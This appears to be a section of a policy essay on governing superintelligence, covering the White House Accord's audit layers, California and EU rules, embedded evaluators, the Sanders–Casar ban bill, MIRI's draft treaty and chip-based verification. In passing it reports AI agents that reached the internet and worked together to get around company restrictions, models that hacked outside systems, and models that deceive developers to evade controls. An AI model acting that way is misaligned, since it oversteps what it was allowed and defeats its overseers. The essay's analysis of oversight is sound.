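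Rendall and his co-authors also question whether China is racing to build superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that China is trying to get there first. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from it. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. A secret Chinese project is still possible, and outsiders might not be able to detect one. But if China is not racing, an American threat to attack its data centres could help persuade its leaders to start.

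The proposal includes sharing safety research, even without an agreement. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, just as neither side in the Cold War wanted the other's nuclear weapons to go off without authorisation. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use. The comparison is less reassuring if the safety research also makes AI more useful, because a government might then hesitate to share it.

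### What sabotage could control

MAIM's supporters have foreseen a possible shift of power, and both Washington and Beijing could prepare for it. But deterrence would also depend on a government knowing how powerful a rival's unfinished AI would be and who would control it. The record of forecasts since 2022 gives little reason to expect governments to know this. States have some control because they can attack computers and buildings, but they cannot be confident of permanently stopping a determined rival. They would also have to act in time, without an agreed sign of when to do so.

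Governments could reduce several of these problems by agreeing beforehand on inspections, red lines and emergency communications, which supports the weak form of the claim. Powell's work poses a more serious problem for the claim, because two governments that understood each other perfectly could still go to war over a shift that both expected. Better forecasts would not prevent that war, but an agreement limiting what the stronger side could do with its power might. The two governments would have to reach that agreement while neither was yet sure of winning.

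## Company audits or a ban on superintelligence

A government has to spy on a rival's AI project before it can sabotage it, but it can question companies on its own territory or pass a law to control them. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Six days later, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an agreement under which the companies would monitor their own models and have outsiders check the monitoring. Both followed incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into computer systems they were not supposed to reach.

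### What companies know and governments don't

Governments need AI companies' help because the companies understand their models better than regulators do. But Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the companies also have their own interests and power. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the $3.3 billion that the federal government put into non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal thinks the companies and the state have not yet reached a stable balance of power. He also warns that if the government oversteps, it could slow innovation and make other countries distrust American AI.

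AI companies don't always know what their own models are doing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

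Even when staff notice a danger, executives may not act. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An auditor could test whether a company's monitoring works and take warnings to people above the executives who ignored them.

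### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence bears the signatures of Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

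1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cyber security, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the monitoring works.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

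If each of the four layers had a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous behaviour, and the layers failed independently, all four would miss it about 0.8 per cent of the time (0.3^4). But the auditors' job, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a company never designed its controls to look for some behaviour, they could work as intended and still miss it. The layers would then tend to fail together, and the chance of all four missing the behaviour would be much closer to 30 per cent. An auditor who also tested the models directly would lower that chance.

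The Accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some with the administration on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

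The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump calls it "morally binding". It says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation is a reason to want the rules in a statute, although it doesn't prove that the money bought lenient terms.

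The administration's side of the arrangement is also vague. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. He had also talked of a ten-person board to police AI safety but had not named any members.

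### Who can stop a release

Under the Accord, only the company can stop a release. An auditor can tell the board that a model is unsafe, and the board can overrule the chief executive, but neither the auditor nor the Super Intelligence Force can veto a release.

The US government has other ways to see models early. In May 2026 several leading developers agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, and an executive order formalised the opportunity for such reviews the following month, according to the consultancy EY. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed order gave the government 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft after industry objected. When officials wanted to stop Anthropic's Fable 5 that June, they used export-control law, and the NSA reportedly also delays some unreleased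 models. The US government can therefore block a model, but nobody has published rules for when it will.

California and the European Union have binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

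The 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, so a company that takes two weeks to notice one can report it to the state 29 days after it began. The definitions are also narrow, because a loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

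The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and order the company to restrict it or take it off the European market. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue 3 per cent of it, or $1.5 billion, whereas California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. But the Act mostly applies to models on the European market, so it gave the EU little power over Claude Mythos Preview.

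| Arrangement | What outsiders can learn | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor learns whether the company's controls work | The company |
| US pre-release reviews | Officials can test a model before the public gets it | The company, unless officials use another power |
| California's law | The state and the public see safety plans and reports; the state also hears of serious incidents | The company |
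| EU AI Act | The Commission can see risk assessments and test models | The Commission, within the EU |

California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom has issued an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). In Congress, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* defines "independent verification organization" and "critical safety incident", terms a federal law would need to make outside checks compulsory.

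### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two companies let outsiders see more than any of these laws requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six employees of METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

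A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People inside a company can learn things that no outside test would reveal. METR did so when it measured the acceleration at Anthropic, but the company's redactions kept outsiders from properly checking the result.

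Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less authority. Bank examiners work for the state, which can order a bank to stop doing something dangerous. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and their only power is to publish what they find. Publicity can still work, especially if investors, customers or legislators pay attention, but it works slowly. If capabilities double every few months, a report that arrives three months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

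### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar want the government to decide which advanced AI companies may build. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), would permanently ban any AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on models trained with 10^25 or more operations, the threshold the EU also uses. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

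Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide and support them with measures such as export controls.

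The most disputed part of the bill is its ban on systems with "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

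Reason argues that this would outlaw AI that companies already have, because the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both of these things. This reading seems right, given how much AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic, according to METR.

Some supporters would say the bill is meant to cover these models, because an AI that speeds up AI research is the clearest route to an intelligence explosion and a law that waited for superintelligence would come too late. But the sponsors described the bill as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on the most advanced systems. Banning possession of a model with a precursor trait goes well beyond that, since it could apply to an ordinary user who has downloaded a capable open model. Congress could fix this by applying the precursor rule only to large developers.

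Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. It would be easier to explain than the original bill, but it would still have to specify how much of the research AI may do. The original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

### MIRI's draft agreement

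An American ban would not stop developers in China. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, drafted a treaty that would cover both countries, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress toward superintelligence until developers could continue safely. People could keep using existing AI.

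The draft sets limits on computing:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times that.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations are legal, but developers must declare them and accept monitoring.
- Owners must register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

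An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. Sixteen of them would therefore do about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and need about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations, so someone with a small unregistered cluster could hardly break it, even on purpose. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, could reach the limit in less than nine hours, so an inspector who visited once a month would probably miss the training run.

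Limits on computing also weaken over time as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, then three years from now a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. MIRI therefore also wants to prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This rule is much more intrusive, because a few people with a modest number of chips can make a discovery about algorithms. MIRI thinks the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but acknowledged that advances in AI could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it did not exist.

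### How inspectors could check a limit

Verification means checking that another party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. For a limit on training, inspectors could proceed in four steps:

1. They find out how many advanced chips exist. Few companies make them, so sales and factory records give a fairly good count of recent production.
2. Owners move their large clusters to declared sites, and inspectors match the chips there against the count.
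3. Inspectors look for hidden sites using satellite images, electricity records, intelligence and whistleblowers.
4. Inspectors check what the declared chips are doing, because the same chips can run a legal model or train an illegal one.

The count has to be very accurate. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 equals about 23 million H100s. If 1 per cent of it escaped the count, the missing chips would equal 230,000 H100s, almost three times what Huawei has at its Inner Mongolia site. In one building, those chips could exceed the limit in about three hours. Such a large site would be hard to hide, but a government that could train a model across long distances might be able to spread the chips over many smaller ones.

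The fourth step is harder because of secrecy, a problem that inspectors would also have faced under the Baruch Plan. James Petrie and several colleagues proposed a way around this in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Their system, known as flexHEG, has the chips check their own compliance and reveal very little else. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a second processor beside the AI chip, with access to the data going in and out, and seals both in an enclosure that detects tampering.
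2. The parties to an agreement write its rules as software, for example that no training run may exceed 10^24 operations. The design is open source, so each side can look for hidden flaws.
3. The second processor counts what the chip does. In a large cluster, these processors exchange their totals, so that a developer can't avoid the limit by dividing a run among many chips.
4. If a job follows the rules, the processor signs a statement saying so. An inspector can check the signature without seeing the model or its data.
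5. If a job breaks the rules, the processor can refuse to run it. If someone opens the enclosure, the device can erase its keys or disable itself, after which it can't produce valid statements.

Governments can't yet rely on this hardware, because the 2025 papers describe only a design, which has no record of resisting attacks. Petrie and his co-authors thought that companies could deploy it by 2027. But a state with excellent laboratories could attack chips in its own buildings for months, and breaking one design might compromise every chip of that type. China would also have to trust that nobody had altered American chips in the factory.

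Chips already sold would lack the system, but they would matter less over time if production kept growing. If the world's stock of AI computing tripled each year and every new chip had the system, new chips would supply two-thirds of the total after one year and eight-ninths after two. In the meantime, inspectors would need cruder methods for the old chips, such as limiting the connections between them so that they could run models but not train large ones.

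### The case for a ban

The main argument for a ban is that nobody should build superintelligence without being able to predict what it would do. Forecasters have misjudged several recent jumps in AI ability, and developers' own systems have surprised them. A government that monitors AI and waits to act is therefore relying on recognising the danger in time. Congress can repeal a mistaken ban, but people may not be able to switch off a superintelligence they regret building.

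A ban also requires less foresight than the alternatives, because officials need to know only what to prohibit. They don't have to work out who will gain from a power shift and how rivals will respond, as they would if they tried to manage it. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, takes this view. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti writes that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

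Sanders and Casar also note that Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. Several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. The public is also more cautious than the administration. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 55 per cent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

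### The case against a ban

Uncertainty is a reason to support a ban, but the effects of a ban are uncertain too. Nobody can say how many diseases superintelligence might cure, or who would build it if law-abiding companies stopped. The benefits lost depend heavily on how long the ban lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe superintelligence would provide 50 units of benefit over fifty years and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the expected value of building it is 50 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, which is positive when p is below a third. People who put the chance at 10 per cent would therefore reject a permanent ban.

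They might still accept a pause. A one-year delay loses at most 1 unit, while avoiding a catastrophe saves 150, because it also preserves the benefits. The pause is worthwhile if a year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1/150, or about 0.7 percentage points. The bill's temporary pause is therefore easier to justify than its permanent ban, provided that researchers use the time well. Some supporters of a ban would reply that human extinction is a loss of far more than 100 units. If the loss is large enough, even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a permanent ban.

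Vague definitions are a more immediate problem. According to the sponsors' early summary, the bill would ban AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reports of the introduced bill describe AI that outperforms people. The difference could decide whether AGI is legal. Current models already beat most people at mathematics and programming but are worse at some ordinary jobs, so even experts acting in good faith would disagree about whether a particular model met the definition. Reason adds that developers could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A company that couldn't tell what was banned might abandon harmless research.

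A limit on the number of operations used in training is much clearer, but that number only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. Developers can also improve a model after training by running it for longer on each problem or giving it better tools. A regulator would have to revise the limit often, and each revision would give companies another chance to lobby.

Rivals are the hardest problem. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If only American companies stopped, China might catch up within a year, though it would probably take longer without American models to learn from. Some AI leaders say they would stop if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January he would support a pause if he knew that other companies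 and countries were pausing too. The next month, Amodei made a similar statement about slowing down.

Such offers are useful only with verification. Suppose a company assigns a value of 3 to a pause that everyone joins, 0 to stopping alone, and 2 to carrying on, whatever the others do. It should stop only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rivals will. At 50 per cent it carries on, even though it would prefer everyone to stop. If inspectors raised its confidence to 80 per cent, it would stop, even though its preferences had not changed. Spending money and engineering effort on verification may therefore do more for a ban than a harsher prison sentence.

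### Britain's compact and China's position

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These aims are closer to the Accord's methods than to a ban, although *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the United States. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

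Even a weakly worded compact would be valuable if it included both the United States and China, because officials could use it to share reports of incidents. But it would do little to limit anyone's AI unless members also agreed on what to measure and who could carry out inspections.

China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month, an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders would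 never discuss limits, but it is not an offer to stop training or admit foreign inspectors, which MIRI's agreement would require.

### The four questions for both routes

| Question | Company audits | A ban |
|---|---|---|
| Was the shift seen coming? | Yes, the companies themselves warn of great power and great danger | Yes, its sponsors expect superintelligence and want to prevent it |
| Were its size and its beneficiaries known? | No, though audits could reveal sudden progress | No, but a ban relies less on knowing |
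| Did a means of control exist? | In part; auditors can inform a company but not overrule it | In part; the United States can restrict its own companies, but nobody can yet reliably verify a worldwide limit |
| Was it used in time? | Too early to say; the first deadlines are in December 2026 and January 2027 | No, Congress has not passed the bill and there is no treaty |

Audits and a ban could work together. Enforcing a ban requires inspectors who understand what happens inside an AI company, and doing audits would train them. Audits matter more if a law lets the government act on the findings. Such a law might start by requiring audits, let officials briefly delay a release when an auditor finds a serious danger, and ban only a few narrowly defined kinds of system.

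A ban also counts against the strong form of the claim. People can decide not to build a machine whose behaviour they can't predict, so failure to understand it would not by itself make control impossible. But they would have to persuade or compel everyone else capable of building it to do the same, and ABC News considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder rules.
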